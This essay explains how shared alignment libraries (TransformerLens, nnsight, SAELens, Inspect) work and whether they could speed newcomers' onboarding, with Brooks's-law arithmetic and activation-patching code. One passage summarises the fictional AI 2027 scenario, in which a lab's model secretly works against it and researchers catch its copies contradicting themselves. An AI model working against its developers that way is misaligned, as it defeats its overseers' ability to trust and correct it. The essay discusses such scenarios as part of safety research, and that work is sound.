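# Shared open-source libraries for alignment research and how quickly newcomers can start work

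## The libraries, the work they are for, and the problem of onboarding

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of the daily work is programming. A researcher loads a model, runs it on some text, records what happens inside it or how it behaves, then changes something and runs it again. Four free, open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs can call) handle much of this work. TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens are for studying the insides of language models, and Inspect is for testing their behaviour.

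These libraries save time for the people who already use them. If alignment work suddenly became urgent, many newcomers would have to become useful within weeks, and a common set of tools might help them do it.

### Inside a language model

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019 that researchers still use for practice, each list has 768 numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 Small has 12.

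Every layer does two things. An attention step lets each position in the text collect information from earlier positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Both steps add their result to the list instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the numbers h computes

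h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To write a longer text it picks a token, appends it and starts again.

An activation is any number the model computes while processing an input, and researchers also use the word for a whole list of such numbers. Unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with each input. A ten-token sentence produces 92,160 activations in GPT-2 Small, counting only the outputs of its 12 layers.

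Reading an activation means saving a copy of it as the model runs. Researchers do this with a hook, a piece of code attached to one point of the model. A hook can also overwrite the activation, which is called an intervention when done deliberately. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, saves the activation at the landmark's name after layer 6, and pastes it into the same place during the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activation carried information about the city and the later layers used it. Reading the activation alone could not have shown that the later layers used it, since a model may compute information that its later layers don't use.

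This kind of work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a model has learned. It requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can do it only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

A single number in an activation rarely has a meaning that a person could name, because models tend to spread one concept over many numbers and to use one number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of features f, only a few of which are above zero at any time, and then rebuilds the activation from them as x̂. In a common version, training pushes down the quantity

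‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how strongly training favors having few active features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a given feature and, with luck, find that they share a subject. The feature's label is the researcher's interpretation of those texts, and the reconstructed activation is only an approximation.

### Evaluations and sandboxes

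An evaluation, or eval, is a structured, repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it needs no access to the model's internals. According to the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an eval consists of a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that puts the questions to the model, and a scorer that grades the answers. The introductory example tests whether a model can track what the people in a story know. In one item, Noah leaves a patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The solver has the model reason step by step, answer, and criticise its own answer. Because the model answers in prose, a second model compares its answer with the target, "pantry".

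A quiz like this is harmless to run, but many evals that matter for safety give the model a task, a command line and some files, and let it act. This means executing code that no human has read, so researchers run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. As long as the isolation holds, a destructive command can damage only a disposable machine. The sandbox also starts every attempt with the same files and programs, which is needed to compare models fairly.

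### Where the four libraries came from

Neel Nanda began TransformerLens, the oldest of the four libraries, under the name EasyTransformer. He had left the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic and tried doing research alone, but "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he wrote on the page for version 1.0.0. Good free software existed for using and training models, but very little for studying their internals. He took the library's core features from the interface of Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own researchers, and wanted users to get from an idea for an experiment to its result as quickly as possible. He also wanted to open the field to people outside well-equipped organisations, and argued that many important problems need only a small model and an online notebook. When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was doing independent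 research and producing resources to help build the field.

Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, later took over as primary maintainer. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he wrote that one of his two immediate goals was to make the library "approachable to as many people as possible" while keeping it powerful for specialists. He now shares the work with Jonah Larson. According to its current documentation, TransformerLens loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families.

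In version 2.0 Meyer also removed some recently added code for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and directed its users to SAELens, Joseph Bloom's library. Bloom and David Chanin are its listed maintainers, alongside many contributors. Researchers use the library to download and analyse SAEs that others have trained, or to train their own.

nnsight answers a shortage of hardware as well as of software. The largest open-weight models do not fit on the computers that most academic groups own. With nnsight a researcher writes an intervention in the style of PyTorch, the standard programming toolkit for neural networks, and either runs it locally or sends it to a remote service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). According to *NNsight and NDIF*, the service keeps large models loaded and runs users' experiments on them. The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, gave Northeastern University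 in Boston $9 million to set it up, and described access of this kind as unavailable in academia at the time. The computer scientist David Bau leads the project, as Northeastern announced in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The computing power comes from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, and NDIF's *The Fabric* now offers researchers free remote access. A network of 63 universities and colleges helps NDIF to find and support users.

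The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), described it as the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had led and released for wider use, and named start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as intended users. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that successful collaboration on testing means having "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations".

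### A sudden need for people

In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has also directed grants to AI safety work, described the situation in which onboarding speed would matter most. In the period she calls "crunch time", AI systems have largely automated AI research, and perhaps 6, 12 or 18 months remain before they become radically superhuman. Her plan for those months relies mainly on AI labour. When she spoke, more than 80% of her organisation's grant money paid human salaries, but she thought that in a few years most of it might go to computing time for AIs. She does not assume that anyone will know at the start whether these AIs are trustworthy, and she treats checking their work as a possible bottleneck, so there would still be work for humans, though it is unclear how many would be needed.

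In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of the next few years, a fictional leading company called OpenBrain comes to suspect that its best model is working against it. It quickly vets "several dozen top external alignment researchers" and brings them in, "quintupling total expertise". The enlarged team isolates frozen copies of the model, asks each one the same questions about its past research and catches them in contradictions. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, people remain on the team even when AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking, because the company does not fully trust the AIs and needs humans to read the reports and argue about them.

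The recruits in the story are already experts in interpretability, so they need clearance and access but hardly any teaching. Real recruits would include capable programmers and scientists who have never attached a hook to a model. The scenario's writers also say they do not endorse many of the choices in it, and in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That timetable would leave years to train people, so saving a few weeks of onboarding would matter much less.

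Governments could also need AI experts quickly. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues outline seven AI-related national security crises that the United States could face within two to five years, and find that most of the relevant expertise is outside government. They write that days matter in a crisis, while federal hiring typically takes months. One of their remedies is a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts who already have security clearances. Software libraries can't shorten the hiring delay, because it comes before a recruit's first day.

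The same is true of the ordinary job market in AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single position, and a senior candidate described eight stages of selection over eight months. Roles still stayed open for months. Most of the job-seekers interviewed had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so their experience may be worse than average. Even so, people who want to work in the field seem to be arriving faster than organisations can hire them.

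Newcomers also take time from the people already on the team. Suppose a group of ten grows to fifty, as in the fivefold expansion in *AI 2027*, and assume for illustration that each of the forty newcomers needs five hours of help a week. The total is 200 hours a week, or 20 for each original member, which is half of a normal working week when the team can least spare the time. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, rests partly on this kind of demand on existing staff. If the newcomers take three months to reach full productivity, their ramp-up also uses a quarter of a twelve-month window or half of a six-month one.

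### Three claims

The hope that shared libraries would help in such a situation combines three separate claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

One claim is that a newcomer who uses a shared library gets to a first useful experiment sooner. A useful experiment has to produce a result that the team can build on. Running a tutorial notebook does not count, though it is much easier to measure. Nanda's stated aim of a small gap between idea and result is related, but it applies to someone who already knows which experiments are worth doing. In 2022 the alternative to TransformerLens was to write the hooks by hand. Today a newcomer can ask an AI coding agent to write them, so a library has to save time compared with an agent working without it, which is harder.

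Libraries may also reduce mentor time, the hours that experienced people spend on each newcomer. Tutorials, documentation and a user forum can answer questions that would otherwise go to a colleague. This claim may matter most, because mentors seem to be scarcer than recruits. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that a major bottleneck for technical organisations was the shortage of senior people who can supervise others, so organisations looked for recruits who need little supervision. MATS describes these findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study. It also reports that perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to teach, is research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope a project without constant guidance. Documentation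 is not much help in teaching this skill. By speeding up newcomers' first experiments, a library could even increase the load on mentors, who would have more results to judge.

The last claim is that skills carry over between teams. Hogarth's hope for a shared approach to evaluations depends on this, as does any plan to move people quickly to wherever they are most needed. If the claim holds, someone who learned Inspect at one institute should start faster at a second organisation that uses it than an equally able person who did not. The obvious obstacle is the internal stack, the private software that an AI company's researchers use. The MATS interviewees listed navigating large production codebases among the skills that candidates lack, and frontier companies often give the job of putting safety methods into products to engineers who already know their systems. On the other hand, TransformerLens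 began when Nanda left a company, lost access to its private tool and rebuilt the parts he missed. He still knew which experiments to run and what a good tool for them looks like, and that kind of knowledge may transfer well even where knowledge of a particular library's commands does not.

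## Theory: why adding people is slow and what a shared tool could change

Adding people speeds up a job to the extent that they can work separately. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, found that software work is hard to divide. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he contrasted it with reaping wheat, where twice as many workers need half the time because they don't need to communicate. Programmers have to learn a project before they can contribute to it, and then they have to keep talking to one another. Both take time, which is why, under Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later.

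### The cost of training and talking

In Brooks's account, a newcomer has to learn the technology, the project's goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. During this ramp-up time they produce little. They also take up mentors' time, since only people already on the project have much of this knowledge. The lost output and the mentoring time both rise in proportion to the number of newcomers.

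The effort of communicating grows faster than the team. If every member has to coordinate with every other, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain. That is 45 links for 10 people, 190 for 20, and 1,225 for 50, the size a group of ten would reach in a fivefold expansion like the one in *AI 2027*. Few teams need all of these links. Even so, V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, whom Brooks quotes, estimated that a large project can sustain growth of only about 30% a year.

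Even in Brooks's own example, his law depends on more than the time spent training new people. Three programmers have four months for a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, so the three would finish at the end of month five. Their manager adds two people, and one of the three spends month three training them while the other two do two person-months of work. Five trained people would then need 1.4 months for the remaining seven person-months. If training were the only source of delay, the larger team would still miss the deadline but would finish about two and a half weeks sooner than the original three. Brooks concludes that it would finish no sooner, because the manager must also divide the work again among five people, which wastes some of what they have done and lengthens testing. This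 extra work would have to reach three person-months to cancel the gain, and Brooks gives no figure for it.

### Simulated projects

Later work made the law less absolute. *On the portability of quantitative software estimation models* (Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, 1988) simulated one software project under several hiring policies, using a model built from published findings and 27 interviews with project managers in five organisations. *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) explained that new staff in the model are less productive than veterans, who lose output while training them. Managers in the model also stop hiring when they think the veterans cannot absorb more people.

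In the base case, managers become reluctant to hire once the time left is less than one and a half times the combined hiring and training delays. In the paper's example, it takes 40 working days to hire someone and 80 more for that person to become fully productive, so managers become reluctant 180 working days before the end. Under a more aggressive policy, borrowed from a growing consulting firm, they become reluctant only 60 days before the end.

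| Hiring policy | Effort (person-days) | Duration (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the team size at the start and keep it | 3,559 | 488 |
| Base case | 3,795 | 430 |
| Keep hiring until late in the project | 4,322 | 373 |

With late hiring, the project took 14% more effort but finished 13% sooner. That is a good trade when time is scarcer than money, as it would be in Cotra's crunch time. Brooks later accepted that his law was a deliberate oversimplification, though he still thought it the best rule of thumb for managers.

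In another of the simulations, staff gave the project only half their time, and it needed twice as many people and 22% more effort. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick attribute about 90% of the extra effort to communication and 10% to training, so a tool that only shortened training could have saved little of it.

These results come from a model, and the main test of it is modest. Abdel-Hamid ran it on one NASA satellite project from outside the five organisations. The project had taken 2,200 person-days instead of the planned 1,100, and the model closely reproduced its history. But matching one project doesn't show that each of the model's more than 100 causal links is right. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid used the same kind of simulation and found that the rates at which staff leave, arrive and settle in can raise a project's cost and duration by as much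 as 40 to 60%. Of these three rates, a shared library could affect only how quickly staff settle in.

### Records of open-source projects

Open-source projects keep a public record of every change, so researchers can compare output with team size directly. Two groups made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, analysed 164 projects. They found that output R grew with the number of active developers c roughly as

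R ∝ c^(4/3)

Doubling the team would then multiply output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. The effect was weaker in large groups. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers in total and found that output per person fell as teams grew. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) cites growing coordination overhead as one cause.

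Both groups later suggested that they disagreed because they had chosen different projects, since most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors and all of Scholtes's had more. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by running each method on both sets. The table gives the number of projects in which output per person rose with team size.

| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
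|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The method mattered far more than the choice of projects. Sornette's group had kept only statistically significant slopes, which removed many of the small ones. Scholtes's group had included each project's first months, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive. Gut and Goldman corrected for both problems and applied both methods to all the projects, which halved the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

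Neither method captures ramp-up well. Sornette's group counted as team members only people who had submitted a change in the same five days. This excluded anyone who spent those days reading documentation, so the weeks in which a newcomer produces nothing hardly show up. Busy weeks before a release may also attract more contributors, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody made anyone else more productive. Scholtes's group counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, including people who had since left.

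Gut and Goldman also describe a follow-up by Gote and colleagues, which found slight gains in output per person for teams under 20 and losses for larger ones. Productivity was lower where developers spent more of their effort editing other people's code, which is nearly all that newcomers to an existing project do at first.

One explanation from Sornette and colleagues would support open recruitment. A few people account for much of a project's output, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. If so, free tools help by making it easy for many people to try the work, even if most of them achieve little. However, the explanation doesn't fully account for their own main example, the Apache web server. Their formula predicts an exponent of about 1.09 from the inequality of contributions, but they measured 1.5.

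### A break-even calculation

The records can't settle whether newcomers would pay off within a few months, but simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014), a blog post, gives a condition for a single newcomer: the time left after training must exceed the effort spent on training divided by the newcomer's later rate of output. The same idea works for a group. Assume that each of k newcomers produces nothing for T weeks, takes up a share m of an expert's time during those weeks, and then works at an expert's full rate. By week H, where H is at least T, the net gain in person-weeks is

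k[(H − T) − mT] = k[H − T(1 + m)]

The newcomers have repaid their cost at week T(1 + m), however many of them there are.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten newcomers each need a quarter of an expert's time during ramp-up, and the deadline is twelve weeks away. If ramp-up takes twelve weeks, the newcomers break even in week 15, and the team has lost 30 person-weeks by the deadline. If it takes eight weeks, they break even in week 10, and the team has gained 20 person-weeks by the deadline.

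Whether a library can bring about such a change depends on how much of the ramp-up is spent learning tools. Suppose ramp-up takes twelve weeks without the library, and that the library removes all of the tool learning, which is a generous assumption.

| Share of ramp-up spent on tools | Ramp-up with the library (weeks) | Net gain by week 12 (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10.8 | −15 |
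| One fifth | 9.6 | 0 |
| One third | 8 | 20 |
| One half | 6 | 45 |

Below one fifth, even with a perfect library, the team is worse off at the deadline than if it had recruited nobody. Reducing mentor time alone would not be enough either, because with a twelve-week ramp-up the newcomers only break even if they need no mentoring at all.

With a longer deadline, recruiting helps the team even if ramp-up is slow. Over 26 weeks, the team gains 110 person-weeks with the slow ramp-up and 160 with the fast one. Over a year, it gains 370 and 420. The library saves four weeks per person, which adds 50 person-weeks in every case, but this changes whether recruiting is worthwhile only when time is very short.

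The formula assumes that newcomers end up as productive as experts, which is doubtful. If a trained newcomer produces half as much as an expert, the gain of 20 person-weeks at an eight-week ramp-up disappears. The formula also leaves out the time people spend communicating. Ten newcomers joining ten experts add 145 communication links. If each link takes 15 minutes a week from both people, the added links take about 22 person-weeks over the twelve weeks, slightly more than the gain.

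A good library might reduce this burden as well. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best when they know how to use one another's modules and don't need to know what is inside them. Brooks at first called this a recipe for disaster, but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right. Someone who attaches a hook through TransformerLens doesn't have to ask a colleague how the model's code works, though they still have to ask what the rest of the team is doing.

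All of this needs real values for T and m. The Shape of Code post reports an unsuccessful search for data on training effort in software projects. For alignment work, the closest data are the learning times measured by training programmes.

### General and specific skills

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a person more productive at many employers, from specific training, which does so only or mainly at the employer that provides it. Knowing how a transformer works is a general skill, while knowing how to use Garcon, Anthropic's private interpretability tool, was largely a specific one. When several teams adopt the same library, what people learn about it becomes general, at least among those teams, so in theory their skills should carry over from one team to another.

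Becker also expected workers in a competitive labour market to pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn. An employer that paid for it could lose the employee to a rival willing to pay for the new skill. Free tutorials and grant-funded courses reduce the cost to workers, which matters if employers have little reason to teach skills that other employers can also use.

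In an emergency, the main advantage of general skills is that people can learn them beforehand. If four of the twelve weeks of ramp-up are spent learning a public library, a volunteer can do that part before the emergency. That leaves eight weeks once the emergency begins, and the volunteer's early learning takes no expert time. Outsiders could not have learned Garcon in advance. A public library can shorten the wait even if it is no quicker to learn than a private tool, as long as it is available early and the team that needs people uses it.

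### Convergence on one tool

Skills carry over more widely if teams choose the same tool, and economists have studied why teams might do so. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985) analysed products, such as telephones, that become more valuable to each user as more people use them. With software the benefit is often indirect, because a popular library attracts more tutorials, add-ons and people who can answer questions.

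W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how such benefits can lead everyone to one product. Suppose that people choose between tools A and B one after another, and that each existing user adds an amount r to a tool's value. Someone who likes A better by an amount d will still choose B once B leads by more than d/r users. Once the lead exceeds d/r for everyone who prefers A, all later users choose B, which Arthur called lock-in. The winner can depend on who happens to choose first, and it need not be the better tool.

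In Paul David's (1985) history of the QWERTY keyboard, offices bought QWERTY typewriters because most trained typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because most offices had it. Typists could change employers without retraining, which is the benefit that shared alignment tools are supposed to bring. David argued that this also kept typists stuck with an inferior layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed that QWERTY was inferior, because the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was weak and some of it came from Dvorak himself.

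Lock-in is probably weaker for research libraries than for typewriter keyboards. A researcher can install two free libraries in an afternoon, and an AI coding agent can translate a short script from one to the other. But easy switching also gives researchers less reason to settle on one library, so several may persist, each with its own users. If the field settles on one, all of its newcomers will bring their questions and bug reports to the same few maintainers.

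### What a library cannot teach

Brooks thought a newcomer must learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work. A library covers only part of the technology, and the other three depend on the team. A newcomer with TransformerLens can overwrite any activation in a model on the first day, but a model has thousands of places to intervene, and the library contains no advice about which ones matter for a given question. Choosing among them takes judgment close to the research taste that MATS's interviewees found hardest to teach.

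Knowledge of why a codebase looks as it does may be just as local. A reply under the Shape of Code post says the hard part of training is passing on the assumptions and design targets behind the code, which are scattered among the members of the team. Brooks had seen about half a dozen projects move between laboratories, and none of the moves succeeded. The new teams in effect started again, even with good documentation and some of the original people. An alignment team that has spent a year on a model will have similar knowledge, such as which results failed to replicate and which dataset has an undocumented flaw.

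Alignment research has an advantage over building an operating system in that many of its experiments are separate. Ten newcomers can study ten behaviours of a model without their code having to fit together, which is closer to reaping wheat. But they share the experts who judge their results, and the formula above assumes that experts do no such work after the ramp-up. Suppose each trained newcomer produces one result a week and an expert needs four hours to check it. In the example with an eight-week ramp-up, the gain falls from 20 person-weeks to 16. The gain would disappear if each result took twenty hours to check, which is conceivable for a surprising finding about a model that may be deceptive but seems too much for routine work.

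## Inside the interpretability libraries: what work they remove

Interpretability libraries can shorten the code for an experiment, though newcomers still have to choose which experiments to run. In the earlier experiment on landmarks, a researcher pastes an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum into a run about the Eiffel Tower, a technique called activation patching. On GPT-2 Small, this takes 21 lines of Python without an interpretability library, 11 with TransformerLens and 8 with nnsight. The gap widens when the researcher moves to a different family of models, or to a model too large for the computer they have.

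### Patching by hand

Most researchers load open-weight models with Transformers, a free library from Hugging Face. A loaded model is a tree of PyTorch modules, which are parts such as a layer or the attention step inside it. A hook is a function that, when attached to a module, receives the module's inputs and output each time the module runs. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output, as PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* specifies.

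```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
layer = model.transformer.h[6]
saved = {}

def hidden(output):
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

def save(module, inputs, output):
    saved["h"] = hidden(output)[:, -6].clone()

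def paste(module, inputs, output):
    hidden(output)[:, -6] = saved["h"]

def run(prompt, hook):
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(hook)
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")).logits
    handle.remove()
    return tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax())

run("The Colosseum is in the city of", save)
print(run("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", paste))
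```

The `save` hook copies the activation, and the `paste` hook overwrites it in place. Position −6 is the sixth token from the end. Both prompts end with the same five tokens, so this is the last token of the landmark's name in both. Counting from the start would be less safe, because the two names may split into different numbers of tokens, and Llama's tokenizer also puts a marker before the text. Python counts from zero, so layer 6 is the seventh layer.

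To repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the researcher has to change more than the model's name. Llama's layers are at `model.model.layers`, GPT-2's are at `model.transformer.h`, and other model families use other names. A layer may also return either the activation itself or a tuple, a fixed list in which the activation comes first. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that Llama's layers stopped returning tuples in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. The function `hidden` above handles both cases, but only someone who knew about the problem would think to write it.

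Hooks of this kind reach only the inputs and outputs of modules, according to the documentation of graphpatch, another patching library. An attention module computes weights that set how much each position draws on every earlier one, but it does this partway through its computation and doesn't always return the weights. A researcher who wants to change them may have to rewrite the module.

An experienced PyTorch programmer could do all this for one small model without much trouble. They would need to find the right module in the model's structure, check what it returns, and remove each hook after use, because a forgotten hook keeps editing every later run.

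### TransformerLens before version 3

Nanda handled the differences between models by writing a single transformer implementation, HookedTransformer. When a user asked for GPT-2 or Llama, TransformerLens downloaded the model's weights (its learned parameters), rearranged them to fit HookedTransformer, and ran that implementation instead of the original. The code had hook points throughout, including inside the attention step, with the same names for every model, so the activation after layer 6 was always `blocks.6.hook_resid_post`. "Resid" is short for residual stream, the list of running totals to which each layer adds its results.

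One command, `run_with_cache`, ran the model and returned its named activations in a dictionary called the activation cache. A researcher who didn't yet know which activation mattered could run a prompt once and look through all of its activations. Another command, `run_with_hooks`, attached hooks for a single run and then removed them, and both commands are still available.

According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, the great advantage of a single implementation was that users could run their interpretability code on another model just by changing the model's name. The drawback was that code covering many slightly different models is hard to read. Nanda advised beginners to start with a separate, cleaner version of GPT-2.

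HookedTransformer also rewrote the weights by default to make activations easier to interpret. Before each attention and MLP step, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream, an operation known as layer norm. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives n(x). Then it multiplies each number by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The next step starts by multiplying the result by a matrix W and adding b. With ⊙ for multiplication number by number, and diag(γ) for a matrix with γ along its diagonal,

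W(γ ⊙ n(x) + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n(x) + (Wβ + b)

Folding the layer norm means storing W diag(γ) and Wβ + b as the new weights. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same thing as before, but a researcher studying the weights no longer has to account for γ and β separately.

For centring, TransformerLens adjusts the weights so that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream already has a mean of zero. This changes the activations but not GPT-2's answers, because GPT-2's layer norm subtracts the mean anyway. Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract a mean, so the same change could alter a Llama model's answers. TransformerLens also centres the final scores. This is harmless for any model that uses softmax, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

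In the landmark example, both runs use the same weights, so folding and centring don't affect the conclusion. They matter in other common analyses. For example, to find which words an activation favours, researchers often multiply it directly by the model's final weights. With unprocessed weights, this method gives attributions that TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes as wrong. A newcomer therefore still has to know which weights an analysis assumes, even though the library does the algebra.

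### The original model behind an adapter

The single implementation fell behind as new models came out. Contributors had to rewrite each new architecture to fit it, and any deviation from the original could introduce bugs. Requests for missing models piled up. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called adding models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered roughly two dozen model families.

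Version 3.0, which Larson released on 17 April 2026, runs the original Hugging Face model. Its TransformerBridge wraps the model with an adapter that maps the parts of one architecture onto a common set of components and attaches hook points with uniform names. Each adapter works for every model with its architecture, so supporting 48 architectures covered about 9,000 models at launch.

GPT-2 illustrates the work an adapter can save. For each token, the model's attention step needs three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, which GPT-2 computes together as one list of 2,304 numbers. Someone writing a hook by hand would have to cut this list into three and then divide each part among the model's 12 attention heads, which run in parallel. TransformerBridge provides separate hook points for the query, key and value, already divided by head.

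The landmark experiment now looks like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The Colosseum is in the city of")

def paste(h, hook):
    h[:, -6] = cache["blocks.6.hook_out"][:, -6]
    return h

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of",
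    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_out", paste)],
)
print(bridge.to_string(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

To use Llama, the user changes the model's name to `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B`, accepts Meta's terms on Hugging Face's site and supplies an access token. The rest of the code can stay the same, but the experiment may not be. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12, so layer 6 is about a fifth of the way through Llama but just past the middle of GPT-2.

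TransformerBridge leaves the weights unprocessed unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old folding and centring. The user should call it only once, because a second call would process the weights again. Undoing it requires reloading the model. Unprocessed weights are also safer for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. In these models, a small numerical error can change which subnetwork a token goes to, according to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*.

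People who learn from older tutorials also need to translate hook names, and the documentation for this is inconsistent. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, the old names work as soon as a model has loaded, but according to the page on compatibility mode, they work only after the call that turns it on. More seriously, TransformerLens's *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` both as the output of the attention step and as the residual stream after attention. In the notation used earlier, these are attention(h) and h + attention(h), and patching one is a different experiment from patching the other. A careful user can find out which it is by comparing the cached values, but a beginner may not realise that there is anything to check.

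Version 3.0 also launched without the old option to spread a model over several GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 GB at the usual precision and fits on one large GPU. The 70-billion-parameter version needs about 140 GB, more than a common 80 GB research GPU can hold.

### nnsight and remote experiments

nnsight also runs the original model, and it keeps the original names. Its users write their reading and editing inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, as though the model had already computed the activations. In the November 2026 release of nnsight, the landmark experiment takes this form:

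```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

gpt2 = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with gpt2.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    source = gpt2.transformer.h[6].output[:, -6].save()

with gpt2.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    gpt2.transformer.h[6].output[:, -6] = source
    logits = gpt2.output.logits.save()

print(gpt2.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
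```

The user doesn't write any hook functions, but does have to call `.save()` on whatever they want to keep after the block ends.

*NNsight and NDIF* describes the original design, in which nnsight turned each block into an intervention graph before running anything. A model's computation is itself a graph, in which operations take in values and produce new ones. The intervention graph holds the researcher's own operations and connects to the model's graph through getters, which take values out of the model, and setters, which put values back in. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, an edit to layer 3 can't depend on layer 9 of the same run, because layer 9 depends on layer 3.

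nnsight has since changed how it carries out the user's code. According to nnsight's guide for AI agents, it now runs the block in a separate thread, a second line of execution inside the same program. Whenever the block needs an activation that the model hasn't computed yet, the thread pauses until a hook delivers it. Users therefore have to request layers in the order in which the model computes them. Asking for layer 5 and then layer 2 causes an error or leaves the program hanging.

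Llama needs a different path to the layer, `model.model.layers[6]`. It may also need a bigger computer, and for this nnsight offers a remote option:

```python
llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of", remote=True):
    source = llama.model.layers[6].output[:, -6].save()
```

With `remote=True` and an access key, nnsight sends the experiment to NDIF, which runs the user's operations inside its own copy of the model and sends back the saved values. Several researchers can use the same copy at once, each with their own interventions.

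Using a model that NDIF has already loaded can save far more work than shorter code does. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB at the usual precision, so it needs at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. A team that runs the model itself has to obtain the GPUs, divide the model among them and adapt its hooks to the divided model. *NNsight and NDIF* reports tests in which the time to set up a model on an ordinary research cluster grew almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF's users skipped the loading.

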